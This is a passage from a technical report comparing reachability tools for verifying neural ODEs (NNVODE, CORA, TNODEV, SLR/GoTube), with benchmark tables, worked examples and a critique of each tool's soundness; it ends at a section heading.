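Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a general neural ODE as a sequence of layers in which at least one is an ODE block, a differential equation with a neural network as its vector field. The others can be ordinary layers, including convolutional ones. NNVODE goes through the sequence and uses the output set of each layer as the input set of the next:

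- For ordinary layers, it uses star sets, either exact or approximate for ReLU and approximate for tanh and sigmoid.
- For nonlinear ODE blocks, it calls CORA with zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes. The activation functions in these blocks have to be continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU.
- For linear ODE blocks, it propagates star sets directly.

Passing a star set to CORA can lose precision. A zonotope cannot represent the triangle from the earlier example, and the smallest box around that triangle has twice its area. Converting a zonotope to a star set loses no precision, because a zonotope is a star set with the inequalities −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1.

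If all layers of an ODE block are linear, their weight matrices multiply to a single matrix A, and the equation becomes dx/dt = Ax + b. For a fixed time t, the flow multiplies the initial state by e^(At) and adds a constant vector, so it maps star sets exactly. This method comes from research on simulation-equivalent reachability, which computes the states at the fixed time steps of a simulation. Anyone who builds a graph with it therefore also needs to enclose the states between those steps.

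A dynamics model with a single nonlinear ODE block needs no star sets, because every cell is a box and every box is a zonotope. If ordinary layers surround the block, the cells must divide the block's state space, since only that state follows a flow that can be repeated every period. Star sets can then show which cells the output layers may map into the unsafe region.

NNVODE began as an extension of NNV, a verifier for neural networks and neural controllers. NNV 2.0, released in 2023, added support for neural ODEs, recurrent networks and image-segmentation networks. It also added support for ONNX and VNNLIB, the standard file formats for networks and their properties.

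### Experiments on dynamics models

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop computer with a two-hour limit per computation. They first compared zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes in CORA, each with fixed or automatically chosen settings. The test models describe a damped oscillator, with zero, one or two extra dimensions in the ODE block. Zonotopes with fixed settings took 34, 146 and 441 seconds respectively. The other three methods took 202 to 654 seconds without extra dimensions, and all timed out with two. The final sets barely differed in size, so the researchers used fixed-setting zonotopes for all later nonlinear blocks. However, their appendix lists only linear layers for the ODE blocks in this comparison, so the small differences may not carry over to strongly nonlinear models.

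They then compared NNVODE with Flow*, with JuliaReach, a reachability toolbox in the Julia language, and with GoTube, whose tubes are guaranteed to enclose the reachable states only with a chosen probability. The table gives the computation times in seconds for the longest horizon and largest starting set of each model.

| Model | Dimension | Horizon | Initial uncertainty | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
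|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | timed out | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 10 | 0.01 | timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 2 | 0.0001 | timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

NNVODE was almost four times faster than JuliaReach on the longest run of the fixed-point attractor, although the paper's discussion describes JuliaReach as the fastest tool in all cases. JuliaReach computed smaller sets than NNVODE on every model except the linear spiral, and GoTube's sets were the largest in most cases.

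Flow* timed out on every nonlinear model, but this is weak evidence about Taylor models in general, because the JuliaReach runs also used them, with polynomials of degree 1 in the starting state. For Flow*, the researchers list orders of 8, 20 and 30 on the cart-pole. A full polynomial in 12 variables has 13 coefficients at degree 1 and 125,970 at degree 8. The researchers acknowledge that they are not experts on every tool and tried only about three to five settings per benchmark. Reaching time 2 with JuliaReach and NNVODE is a clear advance, since Flow* and CAPD failed early on this cart-pole model in the LRT-NG experiments.

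In the adaptive cruise control experiment, a neural ODE learned the motion of two cars from simulated data. The state is each car's position, velocity and acceleration, and the neural ODE predicts how the accelerations change. A separate neural network controls the rear car. NNVODE proved that the rear car keeps a safe distance under the original equations and under two learned models, one linear and one nonlinear. The proof took 14.9 seconds for the original equations, 0.86 seconds for the linear model and 998.7 seconds for the nonlinear one.

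### Experiments on image classifiers

NNVODE can handle much larger models when their ODE blocks are linear. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also tested six classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each with one linear ODE block. For 50 images per test, they checked whether the predicted digit could change if every pixel value shifted by up to 0.5, 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Checking the fully connected models took 0.08 to 0.5 seconds per image. Checking the largest convolutional model, whose ODE block has 2,704 state variables, took 1,064 to 1,736 seconds per image, and NNVODE proved all 50 images robust even for the largest change.

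The researchers also generated random models with two nonlinear ODE blocks and only two to five state variables per block. The times ranged from 3 seconds to about 20 minutes and depended more on the number of state variables than on the number of inputs or outputs.

### Propagating only the boundary

Since the flow maps boundaries onto boundaries, a verifier can propagate only the boundary of the starting set. If the boundary's image lies in a box of safe states, the image of the whole set does too. Liang, Ren and colleagues tested this method on two neural ODEs using CORA's zonotopes in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023).

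The first model was the nonlinear spiral, with a unit square of starting states and a horizon of 6. Dividing each side into k parts gives k² pieces for the square and 4k for its boundary. Liang and colleagues increased k until the proof succeeded, which took 49 pieces for the whole square and 16 for the boundary. Including failed attempts, the whole square took 1,856 seconds and the boundary took 516. The successful attempts alone took 671 and 221 seconds.

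Analyzing only the boundary can be slower than analyzing the whole square. Without splitting, the four edges took 30 seconds, while the whole square took only 3. The boundary saved time once the sets were split, because its proof succeeded with fewer pieces. An edge has no width in one direction, which helps keep its enclosure tight.

On the 12-dimensional cart-pole, with a starting box of half-width 0.001 and a horizon of 1.1, the proof failed for the whole box. It succeeded for the boundary without splitting, in about 7,400 seconds, or roughly 308 seconds for each of the 24 faces. If the proof does need splitting, the boundary has fewer pieces than the box only when each side is split into more than 24 parts, or more than 2n parts in n dimensions.

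The theorem behind the method needs the safe set to have no enclosed holes of any kind, which is a stronger condition than the one stated. Liang and colleagues require only that the safe set be simply connected, meaning that every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This rules out holes in two dimensions, but in three dimensions all of space except a small unsafe box is simply connected, because a loop can pass around the box as it shrinks. An image could surround this box, so that its boundary is entirely safe but its interior is partly unsafe. The convex safe sets in the two neural ODE experiments satisfy the stronger condition.

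### Filling in a cell's image

The same problem arises when building a graph. Leaving out the edge from C to D requires a proof that the image of C misses D, so the "safe set" is everything outside D, and that set has a hole. For example, let f(x, y) = (x, y), and suppose the flow multiplies every state by 4.5 over one sampling period. The image of the cell [0, 1] × [0, 1] is then the square [0, 4.5] × [0, 4.5]. On a grid of closed unit cells, the image meets 36 cells but its boundary touches only 27, so a graph based on the boundary alone would lack nine edges.

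The simplest repair is to enclose all the boundary pieces in one convex set, such as a box or a zonotope, which then also contains the interior. Liang and colleagues use such a set when they pass a boundary's image on to further layers.

A tighter repair, put together for this report, uses the grid. The builder marks every cell that the boundary's enclosure touches, which divides the unmarked cells into connected groups. No group contains any of the image's boundary, so each is entirely inside or entirely outside the image. If the enclosure stays within the domain, any group that reaches the domain's border is outside, because the image is bounded, and the builder adds edges to all cells in the other groups. If the enclosure leaves the domain, a group at the border may also be inside, so the builder should add edges to its cells too unless a further test excludes them.

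On a grid, neighbouring cells share their faces, so the builder can propagate each face once and use the result for both cells. This takes about n runs per cell in n dimensions, compared with one run for the whole cell. Boundary analysis is therefore worth the extra runs only if the tighter enclosures remove enough spurious transitions or allow a coarser grid.

### From zonotopes and star sets to edges

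A zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G meets the cell from a to b if there is a vector β with

−1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 and a ≤ c + Gβ ≤ b.

These conditions are all linear, so a linear program can determine whether such a β exists. For a star set, the set's own inequalities replace the bounds on β. The builder adds an edge if a solution exists or if the solver can't determine whether one does.

For example, the cell [3.5, 4] × [2, 2.5] lies inside the smallest upright box around the hexagon from the earlier example. The sum of the two coordinates is at most 5 in the hexagon and at least 5.5 in the cell, so there is no edge. Whenever a zonotope and a cell are disjoint, some direction l separates them in this way, here l = (1, 1). The largest value of l·x over the zonotope is

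l·c + |l·g₁| + … + |l·gₚ|,

which gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5. The builder can recheck this comparison in interval arithmetic, so removing an edge does not have to depend on the solver's rounding.

CORA has exact and faster approximate tests for whether a zonotope meets a box. Althoff and colleagues explain in the manual that a negative answer from an approximate test is reliable, while a positive one may be wrong. A false positive only adds a spurious transition. For polynomial zonotopes, CORA has only the approximate test.

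CORA can also divide a state space into cells and abstract a system to a Markov chain, a graph whose transitions have probabilities. A safety proof does not need the probabilities.

### The cost of a whole grid

The published times allow a rough estimate for a whole grid. The nonlinear spiral took 46.2 seconds for 10 time units, or about 4.6 seconds per unit. An uncertainty of 0.1 in each direction corresponds to a cell 0.2 wide, so 625 cells cover a 5-by-5 square. With a sampling period of 1, computing all the enclosures would take about 48 minutes on the same computer.

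For the fixed-point attractor, NNVODE took 1.3 seconds to analyze half a time unit from an initial uncertainty of 0.01. Covering a five-dimensional unit cube with cells 0.02 wide takes 312.5 million cells, which would take almost 13 years to process one after another. Cells can be processed in parallel, but at this speed, grids this fine are practical only in low dimensions. Wider cells require fewer runs but increase the linearization error.

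These estimates may be somewhat too high because each published time can include preparation that all cells could share. For example, CORA derives formulas for linearizing the vector field, and *CORA 2018 Manual* notes that earlier versions derived them again for every analysis. All cells have the same vector field, so a builder can derive the formulas once. The linear programs for the edges add little time in two dimensions, but they may add more in higher dimensions, where a wide enclosure can have many candidate cells.

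### Rounding errors in CORA and NNVODE

CORA's enclosures account for truncation and linearization errors, but the 2016 version ignores floating-point rounding errors. Althoff and Grebenyuk state in *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016* that this is also true of CORA's new interval arithmetic, which replaced INTLAB after INTLAB became commercial. They explain that rounding is difficult to handle for transcendental functions, which include tanh.

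CORA's test for whether one set contains another has a tolerance to counteract floating-point errors, according to the 2026 manual by Althoff and colleagues. A larger tolerance makes the test more likely to accept points near the boundary. This can make a safety proof unsound, because a reachable set that extends slightly beyond the safe region could pass the test.

NNVODE has the same weakness wherever it relies on CORA. It defines soundness for exact sets. The linear programs for star sets add another source of error because ordinary solvers accept small violations of the constraints. By contrast, Geretti and colleagues report in *ARCH-COMP25 Nonlinear Dynamics* that Ariadne, a C++ library for reachability analysis, controls rounding in all its operations.

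A builder who uses CORA could enlarge every target cell by a small margin, such as 10⁻⁶. Rounding errors will usually be far smaller, so the margin makes a missing edge unlikely. But a complete proof requires a bound on the accumulated rounding error, found either by analysing CORA's calculations or by repeating them with outward rounding.

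## Mixed monotonicity and TNODEV: boxes from one simulation

Zonotopes and star sets turn and stretch with the flow, and tracking them often takes seconds or minutes per starting set. Mixed monotonicity tracks only an axis-aligned box. It uses a second differential equation with twice as many variables, half for the box's lower corner and half for its upper corner, so a single simulation moves both corners forward. *TIRA* (2019), which presents a MATLAB toolbox for interval methods of this kind, explains that some of these methods need a fixed number of simulations, while others need a number proportional to the dimension.

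Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel used this toolbox to apply the method to neural ODEs in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (2025). In June 2026 they followed up with TNODEV, a verifier that splits the initial set and repeats the computation wherever the first box is too wide.

### From the Jacobian to a doubled system

A system is monotone if raising any coordinate of the starting state never lowers any coordinate of a later state. The solutions from the two corners of a cell then bound all the others. Few trained networks have this property, so the method separates the influences that push a coordinate up from those that push it down. It needs a decomposition function g(x, x̂) with three properties:

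- g(x, x) = f(x) for every state x.
- gᵢ never decreases when another coordinate xⱼ of the first argument rises.
- gᵢ never increases when any coordinate of the second argument rises.

The lower corner x̲ and the upper corner x̄ then move according to

dx̲/dt = g(x̲, x̄) and dx̄/dt = g(x̄, x̲).

To find g, TNODEV first encloses the reachable tube with CORA and bounds every entry of the Jacobian of f over that tube by interval arithmetic. gᵢ uses xⱼ if the entry ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ is never negative over the tube, and x̂ⱼ if it is never positive. If the entry can change sign but never falls below −p, the builder can keep xⱼ and add the term p(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ). The slope of gᵢ is then at least 0 in xⱼ and −p in x̂ⱼ, and the added term is zero when xⱼ = x̂ⱼ. The diagonal entries need no treatment.

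These steps require only a Lipschitz vector field, so they also apply to ReLU networks. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021), which covers ordinary networks, gives an automatic way to bound activation slopes locally.

### A network with two tanh neurons

Suppose the one-neuron model gains a second coordinate:

dx/dt = −tanh x and dy/dt = tanh 2x − tanh x.

Take the cell [1, 1.25] × [0, 0.25] and a period of 1. The first coordinate behaves as before, so it stays between 0.4199 and 1.25. The only off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian that isn't zero is

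∂f₂/∂x = 2 sech² 2x − sech² x.

It ranges from −0.282 to 0.217 over the tube. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives the looser range [−0.79, 0.78], so p = 0.79. The doubled system is

- dx̲/dt = −tanh x̲
- dy̲/dt = tanh 2x̲ − tanh x̲ − 0.79(x̄ − x̲)
- dx̄/dt = −tanh x̄
- dȳ/dt = tanh 2x̄ − tanh x̄ + 0.79(x̄ − x̲)

and it starts from x̲ = 1, y̲ = 0, x̄ = 1.25 and ȳ = 0.25. At time 1 the x-interval is [0.4199, 0.5596], which is exact. The y-interval depends on how the builder chooses g.

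| Choice of g | y-interval at time 1 | Needs a tube first |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.79, from interval arithmetic | [0.117, 0.640] | yes |
| p = 0.282, from the exact range of slopes | [0.217, 0.540] | yes |
| g₂ = tanh 2x − tanh x̂ | [0.162, 0.594] | no |
| True range, for comparison | [0.234, 0.523] | |

On a grid with cells 0.25 wide, every interval in the table meets the same three rows, and the x-interval meets two columns, so the cell gets six edges. The edge to [0.25, 0.5] × [0, 0.25] is spurious, because solutions that end in the left column have a y-coordinate above 0.25. Even the smallest upright box around the true image overlaps this target cell, so a box can't exclude it.

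The third choice of g uses the fact that tanh 2x never decreases and −tanh x never increases. The signs hold for all states, so the builder needs neither a tube nor a Jacobian. The same sorting works for any network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Each input to a neuron comes from x or x̂, depending on the signs of the weights along its path.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds this property into the architecture, so that two evaluations of the network give an enclosure of its outputs. Its tests on dynamical systems use discrete time steps, but a vector field with that architecture would also remove the need for a tube. The paper also proves that the tightest enclosure obtainable by writing a function as a difference of two monotone functions is as wide as the function's total variation. For example, a function that rises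 by 0.1 and then falls by 0.1 has a range of width 0.1, but its enclosure is at least 0.2 wide.

Other decompositions are tighter but take more computation. *Tight decomposition functions for continuous-time mixed-monotone systems with disturbances* computes the tightest one by solving an optimization problem at each state; this problem sometimes has a closed-form solution. For systems controlled by a neural network, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) combines the doubled system with existing network verifiers. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) gives one such combination explicitly, where the verifier CROWN bounds the network between two linear functions.

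### Why no solution can leave the box

Suppose a solution x(t) starts in the cell and later touches a lower face of the moving box, so that xᵢ = x̲ᵢ while the other coordinates still lie between the corners. Its velocity in that coordinate is fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(x, x). Replacing the first argument by x̲ lowers the other coordinates and leaves the i-th unchanged, so gᵢ cannot rise. Replacing the second argument by x̄ raises that argument, so again gᵢ cannot rise. Hence

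fᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x̲, x̄) = dx̲ᵢ/dt.

The solution moves up at least as fast as the lower face and cannot cross it. The same argument applies to the upper faces, and a standard limiting argument covers the case of equal speeds. The proof holds at every time, so the doubled system also encloses the states between samples.

This argument uses the signs of g's slopes everywhere between the solution and the corners. The Jacobian bounds must therefore hold throughout the box, but the box can grow beyond the tube the bounds came from. For example, under the rotation f(x, y) = (y, −x), no solution from the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] gets further than 1.41 from the origin, but the doubled system gives a box with half-width eᵗ, which is 2.72 at time 1. The bounds still hold in this larger box because the Jacobian is constant. The slopes of a tanh network may change sign outside the tube, and the inequality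 can then fail.

In the TNODEV paper, Sayed and colleagues bound the Jacobian over the tube but describe no check that the corners stay inside it. A builder can add this check and, if a corner leaves the tube, enlarge the tube, recompute the bounds and run the simulation again.

The tube must also be correct. TNODEV takes it from CORA, so any rounding error that CORA does not account for carries over to the Jacobian bounds. Rounding the constant p upwards is safe, however, because any large enough value gives a valid g.

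### The error of the solver that moves the corners

The proof is about the exact solution of the doubled system, but TNODEV computes it with an ordinary numerical solver. The paper and its appendices don't name the solver, state its tolerance, or bound its error. The one soundness theorem covers the linear ODE blocks in image classifiers, where TNODEV uses a matrix exponential instead of the doubled system. For all the other benchmarks, "sound" means that the exact corners enclose the reachable set if the tube and the Jacobian bounds are correct. This guarantee doesn't cover the corners the program returns.

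A very coarse solver can wrongly remove edges from the abstraction. Moving the corners in the two-neuron example with a single Euler step of length 1 gives the x-interval [0.2384, 0.4017]. This is the Euler image from the one-neuron model, and the edges to the right-hand column disappear again.

An adaptive solver makes much smaller errors, but they can still matter for narrow sets. By default, MATLAB's standard solver ode45 accepts an estimated error per step of a thousandth of a coordinate's size. For a coordinate near 2.4, as in the fixed-point attractor, this allows an estimated error of up to 0.0024 in one step, which is 8% of the average width of TNODEV's final box for that model (0.030).

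Validated integration would close this gap with moderate extra computation. The doubled system starts from a single point with 2n coordinates rather than a wide initial set, so the solver's intervals should stay narrow over a short period. The builder takes the lower end of the interval for each coordinate of x̲ and the upper end for each coordinate of x̄, so the resulting box contains the exact one.

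With tanh neurons and constant p, the doubled system is as smooth as f, so existing verified solvers apply. TUHH's *DEMOAWA Short demonstration of the AWA toolbox* presents a MATLAB version of Lohner's solver that a user calls much like ode45, except that it also takes the Jacobian. INTLAB offers the Taylor model solver described earlier. Auer, Gillner and Alexandre dit Sandretto propose a verified Runge–Kutta solver that runs entirely on a graphics processor and propagates many subdivided sets in parallel, which would suit a grid. A ReLU network would need a solver that doesn't rely on derivatives. Nobody seems to have combined these parts for a neural ODE.

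### What a simulated counterexample proves

TNODEV simulates solutions from the corners, the centre and random points of the initial set before it computes any box. If a solution ends outside the safe set, TNODEV returns "falsified" and that trajectory. Sayed and colleagues call this verdict conclusive because the trajectory is an explicit counterexample.

The evidence depends on the simulation's accuracy, because the computed end state may lie just outside the safe set while the exact solution from the same starting state ends just inside. The earlier example with f(x) = −10x is an extreme case, in which only the Euler solution is unsafe. If the model is the solver's output rather than the flow, the verdict is reliable as long as TNODEV uses the same solver and settings.

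For the flow, one validated run from the sampled state is enough to check a counterexample. If the enclosure of the end state lies entirely outside the safe set, the counterexample is genuine. If the enclosure is partly inside the safe set, TNODEV should continue as though it had found no counterexample. None of the 18 runs in the paper's main results ended in a "falsified" verdict, so this weakness doesn't affect them.

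### Speed and width of a single box

Sayed and colleagues timed one reachability call on two models that also appear in the NNVODE experiments. They measured the size of an enclosure by the side length of a cube with the same volume.

| Model | Measure | TNODEV | NNV 2.0 | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral, 2 dimensions | average width | 2.031 | 0.507 | 0.467 |
| | time (s) | 0.30 | 4.20 | 24.99 |
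| Fixed-point attractor, 5 dimensions | average width | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| | time (s) | 0.32 | 2.16 | 12.34 |

On the spiral, TNODEV is 14 times faster than NNV 2.0 and 83 times faster than CORA, but its box is about four times as wide as their enclosures. On the attractor, it is 7 and 39 times faster, respectively, and its box is narrower than NNV 2.0's. The sizes are not fully comparable, because NNV 2.0's is for the box around the final star set, while CORA's is for the zonotope itself. Someone who computes the abstraction's transitions from axis-aligned boxes would lose part of CORA's advantage.

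It is also unclear whether TNODEV's reported time includes computing the CORA tube it needs to bound the Jacobian. The whole TNODEV call takes 0.30 seconds, while CORA takes 24.99, so either the tube comes from a much coarser CORA run or the reported time leaves it out. The paper's list of the computations in a call includes the Jacobian bounds, the assembly of g and the simulation, but not the tube.

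Rotation makes the boxes on the spiral wide. In the rotation example, the doubled system's box grows by a factor of e^(2π) per turn. Repeated boxing approaches the same factor as its steps get shorter, so the doubled system behaves like boxing at every instant.

Restarting the computation can't remove this growth, because a doubled system restarted from its own state continues along the same curve unless new Jacobian bounds change g. The 2025 experiments by Sayed and colleagues support this. Their incremental variant stops at intermediate times and restarts from the latest box. On the spiral, it took 63 seconds instead of 0.66 and got the same tightness score, 24.59. CORA scored 1.61, and lower is better.

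Two other variants had mixed results. Treating each face of the starting box separately lowered the spiral's score to 12.05 and took 2.84 seconds, but made no difference on the attractor. A "sampled-data" variant bounds how the end state depends on the starting state, instead of the Jacobian of f. It scored 12.14 on the spiral but raised the score on the attractor's first two coordinates from 2.29 to 33.57.

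The single-step method is about 30 times faster than CORA on the spiral and about 16 times faster on the attractor when CORA runs on the full starting set. The researchers' 2025 slides give speed-ups of 25 and 131, which need correcting. Both figures use CORA's slower boundary-only run, and the spiral figure compares it with the boundary variant of the researchers' method instead of the single-step method.

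### The refinement loop

Computing one box takes little computation, but the box is wide, so TNODEV computes many. It keeps a queue of pieces of the initial set and encloses the final states of each piece in a box. A piece passes if its box lies inside the safe set. Otherwise, TNODEV cuts the piece in half along one coordinate and adds both halves to the queue. It returns "safe" once the queue is empty, or "unknown" if it reaches 5,000 iterations or two hours first.

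The choice of coordinate matters a great deal in high dimension. Sayed and colleagues compare three rules:

- The naive rule cuts the widest side.
- The sensitivity rule multiplies each side's half-width by the largest Jacobian entry in the matching column, and cuts where the product is greatest.
- The gradient rule moves the piece slightly along each coordinate, recomputes the box and cuts where its width changes most.

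On the 12-dimensional cart-pole model, the naive rule needed 1,019 verified subsets and 2.73 minutes, while the sensitivity rule needed 32 subsets and 56 seconds. Every side of the initial set is 0.0002 wide, so the naive rule has no basis for choosing one coordinate over another. Cutting ten of the coordinates once each would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, close to the number it needed. The sensitivity rule concentrates its cuts on the coordinates that drive the motion. The model is not a pure neural ODE because it includes the physics of the cart and pole.

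The sensitivity rule is sometimes slower than the naive rule. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark with a nonlinear learned model of the cars, it took 29.6 minutes for 19 subsets, while the naive rule took 20.0 minutes for 21. The gradient rule failed on four of the six benchmarks, including the cart-pole, where it verified no subset in 5,000 iterations. The rule needs one extra reachability call per coordinate for every cut. It also measures how the box changes when a piece moves, whereas a cut shrinks the piece.

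### Boxes in image classifiers

TNODEV's boxes lose more precision when the ODE block has hundreds of state variables. Sayed and colleagues tested two convolutional MNIST classifiers from the NNVODE experiments, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.5. On the smaller one, whose linear ODE block has 676 variables, TNODEV proved 29 of 50 images robust and NNV 2.0 proved 49. TNODEV's faster mode took 2.2 seconds per image, against 10.8 for NNV 2.0. On the larger one, with 1,690 variables, TNODEV proved 30 images robust and NNV 2.0 proved 50, with times of 0.83 and 166 seconds respectively. When the researchers doubled the permitted change, TNODEV proved only one image robust on each network.

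NNV 2.0 handled the layers before and after the block in both pipelines, so the gap comes from the block. Star sets follow the block's linear flow exactly, whereas TNODEV encloses the image in the smallest axis-aligned box. To get the maximum for each output coordinate, it pairs positive entries of the flow's matrix with the upper ends of the input intervals and negative entries with the lower ends. It does the reverse for the minimum. Even the smallest box made the total interval width about seven times larger on the smaller network.

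The doubled system did even worse. It proved no image robust on either network when all 784 pixels could change, and proving one image robust took about 26 minutes when only one pixel could change. This weakens Sayed and colleagues' 2025 claim that the method is particularly suited to high-dimensional applications. Running one simulation is still practical in high dimension, but the resulting box can be too wide to prove anything when many variables influence each other.

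### From verified subsets to transitions

TNODEV's loop and a transition graph both divide a set into boxes and enclose the states reachable from each. However, the loop divides one initial set and, for a neural ODE on its own, checks a single final time. It doesn't relate the end box of one subset to the starting box of another, so there are no edges between subsets. The 32 cart-pole subsets therefore show where the state can be at the end of one run, but not where it goes next.

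The loop would give a proof for unlimited time if every end box lay inside the initial set, since the next run would then start from states already covered. The cart-pole benchmark instead checks end boxes against a safe set that is far larger than the initial set in every coordinate, so an end box can pass without returning to the initial set.

To build a graph, one replaces the single initial set with the cells of a grid and makes the same call for each cell, with the sampling period as the final time. Control theorists have used the discrete-time form of mixed monotonicity to build finite abstractions, but no published work seems to do so for neural ODEs with the continuous-time form. The steps for each cell are:

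1. Enclose the tube and bound the Jacobian over it, or use a g whose signs hold everywhere.
2. Solve the doubled system with a validated solver.
3. Check that the corners stayed where the Jacobian bounds hold.
4. Find the lowest and highest grid index that the final box meets along each axis, and add edges to all cells in that range.
5. Mark the cell as unsafe if any box along the way meets the unsafe set.

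The fourth step is simpler than the tests for zonotopes and star sets because it needs no linear program. The edges from a cell always lead to a rectangular block of cells, so two indices per axis are enough to store them. For the fifth step, the validated solver must return intervals that cover whole time steps.

The wide boxes add many edges to a graph. The spiral's initial set is a square with sides of 0.4. On a grid of cells that size, a square box 2.03 wide meets at least 36 cells, and one 0.467 wide meets between 4 and 9. A builder can cover each cell with smaller pieces, as before, and use the sensitivity rule to choose where to cut. The loop needs a different stopping rule, because there is no safe set to check a cell's box against. One option is to stop cutting when the number of edges no longer falls.

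The work on tight decomposition functions gives a way to tell real edges from spurious ones. Running the doubled system backwards in time produces a box that lies inside the reachable set. If this box overlaps a target cell, the edge to that cell is real and further cutting will not remove it.

### Ten cells per axis in twelve dimensions

A uniform grid with 10 cells per axis has 100 cells in two dimensions, 100,000 in five and 10¹² in twelve. On the cart-pole, the naive run processed 2,037 pieces in 164 seconds on a 16-core computer, or about 0.08 seconds each. At that rate, 10¹² cells would take about 2,500 years. If each final box crosses just one grid line per axis, every cell has 2¹² = 4,096 outgoing edges, and the graph has about 4 × 10¹⁵ edges. Storing index ranges instead of separate edges reduces the storage needed to roughly 24 terabytes, at one byte per index.

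Such a grid would still be coarse. If it covered the cart-pole's safe set, its cells would be 0.003 wide in the cart's position and 0.04 wide in each neuron of the controller. That is 15 to 200 times as wide as the initial set that TNODEV had to cut into 32 pieces. Covering the safe set with cells as small as that initial set would take about 6 × 10³⁶ cells.

The difficulty is the number of cells, not the individual call. PIRK, a parallel tool that Devonport and Khaled developed with colleagues, combines mixed monotonicity with Runge–Kutta integration and has handled systems with up to four billion state variables. But with 30 variables, a grid with only two cells per axis would have more than a billion cells.

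A builder can avoid part of this computation by finding edges only for cells that the search reaches. If the solutions from the starting cells soon gather in a small region, the search may visit a tiny fraction of the grid. Wide boxes reduce this benefit because every spurious edge can lead to a cell that needs its own call. In 12 dimensions, a box that overlaps three cells instead of two along each axis has 531,441 successors instead of 4,096.

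## SLR and GoTube: tubes that hold with a stated probability

The doubled system bounds every solution from a cell with a single simulation, but its boxes are wide. Another approach is to simulate many solutions from the same starting set and infer how far the rest can stray. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR). SLR picks the solutions at random, so its enclosures are correct only with a probability that the user chooses. GoTube, a later tool from several of the same researchers, replaces the slowest parts of SLR with statistical estimates.

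### The farthest state from the centre

SLR starts from a ball with centre x₀ and radius δ₀. For a given time t, let d(x) be the distance between φ(t, x) and φ(t, x₀). The largest value of d over the starting ball, m*, is the radius of the smallest ball around φ(t, x₀) that contains every solution at time t. The flow carries boundaries to boundaries, so the farthest state comes from the surface of the starting ball, and SLR searches only there.

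In one dimension, the surface consists of two states. For the one-neuron model dx/dt = −tanh x and the cell [1, 1.25], the centre moves to 0.4873 in one time unit and the endpoints move to 0.4199 and 0.5596. The larger distance is 0.0723, and no sampling is necessary. In two or more dimensions, the surface has infinitely many states. At each instant, SLR repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random state on the surface, with every part of the surface equally likely, and integrate it to time t.
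2. Unless an earlier cap already covers it, climb to a nearby local maximum of d by following the gradient.
3. Record m, the largest distance found so far.
4. Draw a cap around each visited state, within which d cannot exceed μm.
5. Stop when the caps make it likely enough that m* is at most μm.

The tightness factor μ is slightly above 1, for example 1.1. The final ball has radius μm, and since m never exceeds m*, this radius is at most 10 per cent larger than necessary when μ is 1.1. The paper's pseudocode returns m, but the guarantee is for μm, so anyone who implements it has to multiply the result by μ.

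The gradient in step 2 requires the derivative of the flow with respect to the starting state, which SLR computes by solving the variational equation alongside the trajectory. Gruenbacher and colleagues estimate that this takes half the time of the usual backward method for training neural ODEs. They measure distances in the metric from LRT-NG.

### Caps that need no further search

Suppose the flow stretches no vector near x by more than a factor of λ. Moving the starting state by r then changes d by at most λr, so d stays at or below μm within the radius

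r = (μm − d(x)) / λ.

For example, let m = 0.5, μ = 1.1 and λ = 2. A sample that ends at distance 0.4 gets a cap of radius 0.075, because no state in that cap can end farther than 0.4 + 2 · 0.075 = 0.55. Finding a larger m enlarges every cap, so climbing is worth the extra computation.

The bound λ has to hold throughout the cap, but the size of the cap depends on λ. So SLR first bounds the stretching factor over the whole starting ball, computes r, and then repeats the calculation on a smaller region around x, as long as that region still contains the resulting cap. It computes λ by solving the variational equation in interval arithmetic, where the wrapping effect can return. A looser λ makes the caps smaller, so SLR needs more samples, but it doesn't widen the ball.

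### The probability of covering the farthest state

Let x* be the starting state whose solution ends farthest from the centre. If any cap contains x*, the final ball is correct. A cap of fixed radius contains x* with a probability p equal to the cap's share of the surface. For N samples with shares p₁ to p_N, SLR computes the coverage probability as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

On a circle of radius 0.25, the cap from the example covers 9.6 per cent of the circumference. With caps of that size, the coverage probability exceeds 99 per cent after 46 samples.

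This formula wrongly assumes that a cap's size is independent of its position. Samples that end near the centre get the largest caps, and they are often far from x*. One example is a linear model with 12 coordinates, where dx₁/dt = 0 and dxᵢ/dt = −10xᵢ for the other eleven. After one time unit, the first coordinate is unchanged and the others are almost zero. If the starting ball has radius 1, then d(x) is very close to |x₁|, and λ and m* are both 1.

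Suppose a program uses this formula with μ = 1.1 but does not climb. Its computed confidence reaches 99 per cent after roughly 1,300 samples. The farthest sample typically ends at a distance of about 0.83, so the ball has a radius of about 0.91 and misses the states near distance 1. The ball is correct only if some sample ends beyond 0.909, which has a probability of about 2 per cent. Raising that probability to 99 per cent would take about 276,000 samples.

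Climbing avoids the error in this example, because the gradient leads from almost any sample to one of the two farthest states. But the formula doesn't measure how much climbing helps, and climbing may help little on a surface with many local maxima.

### How many samples are enough

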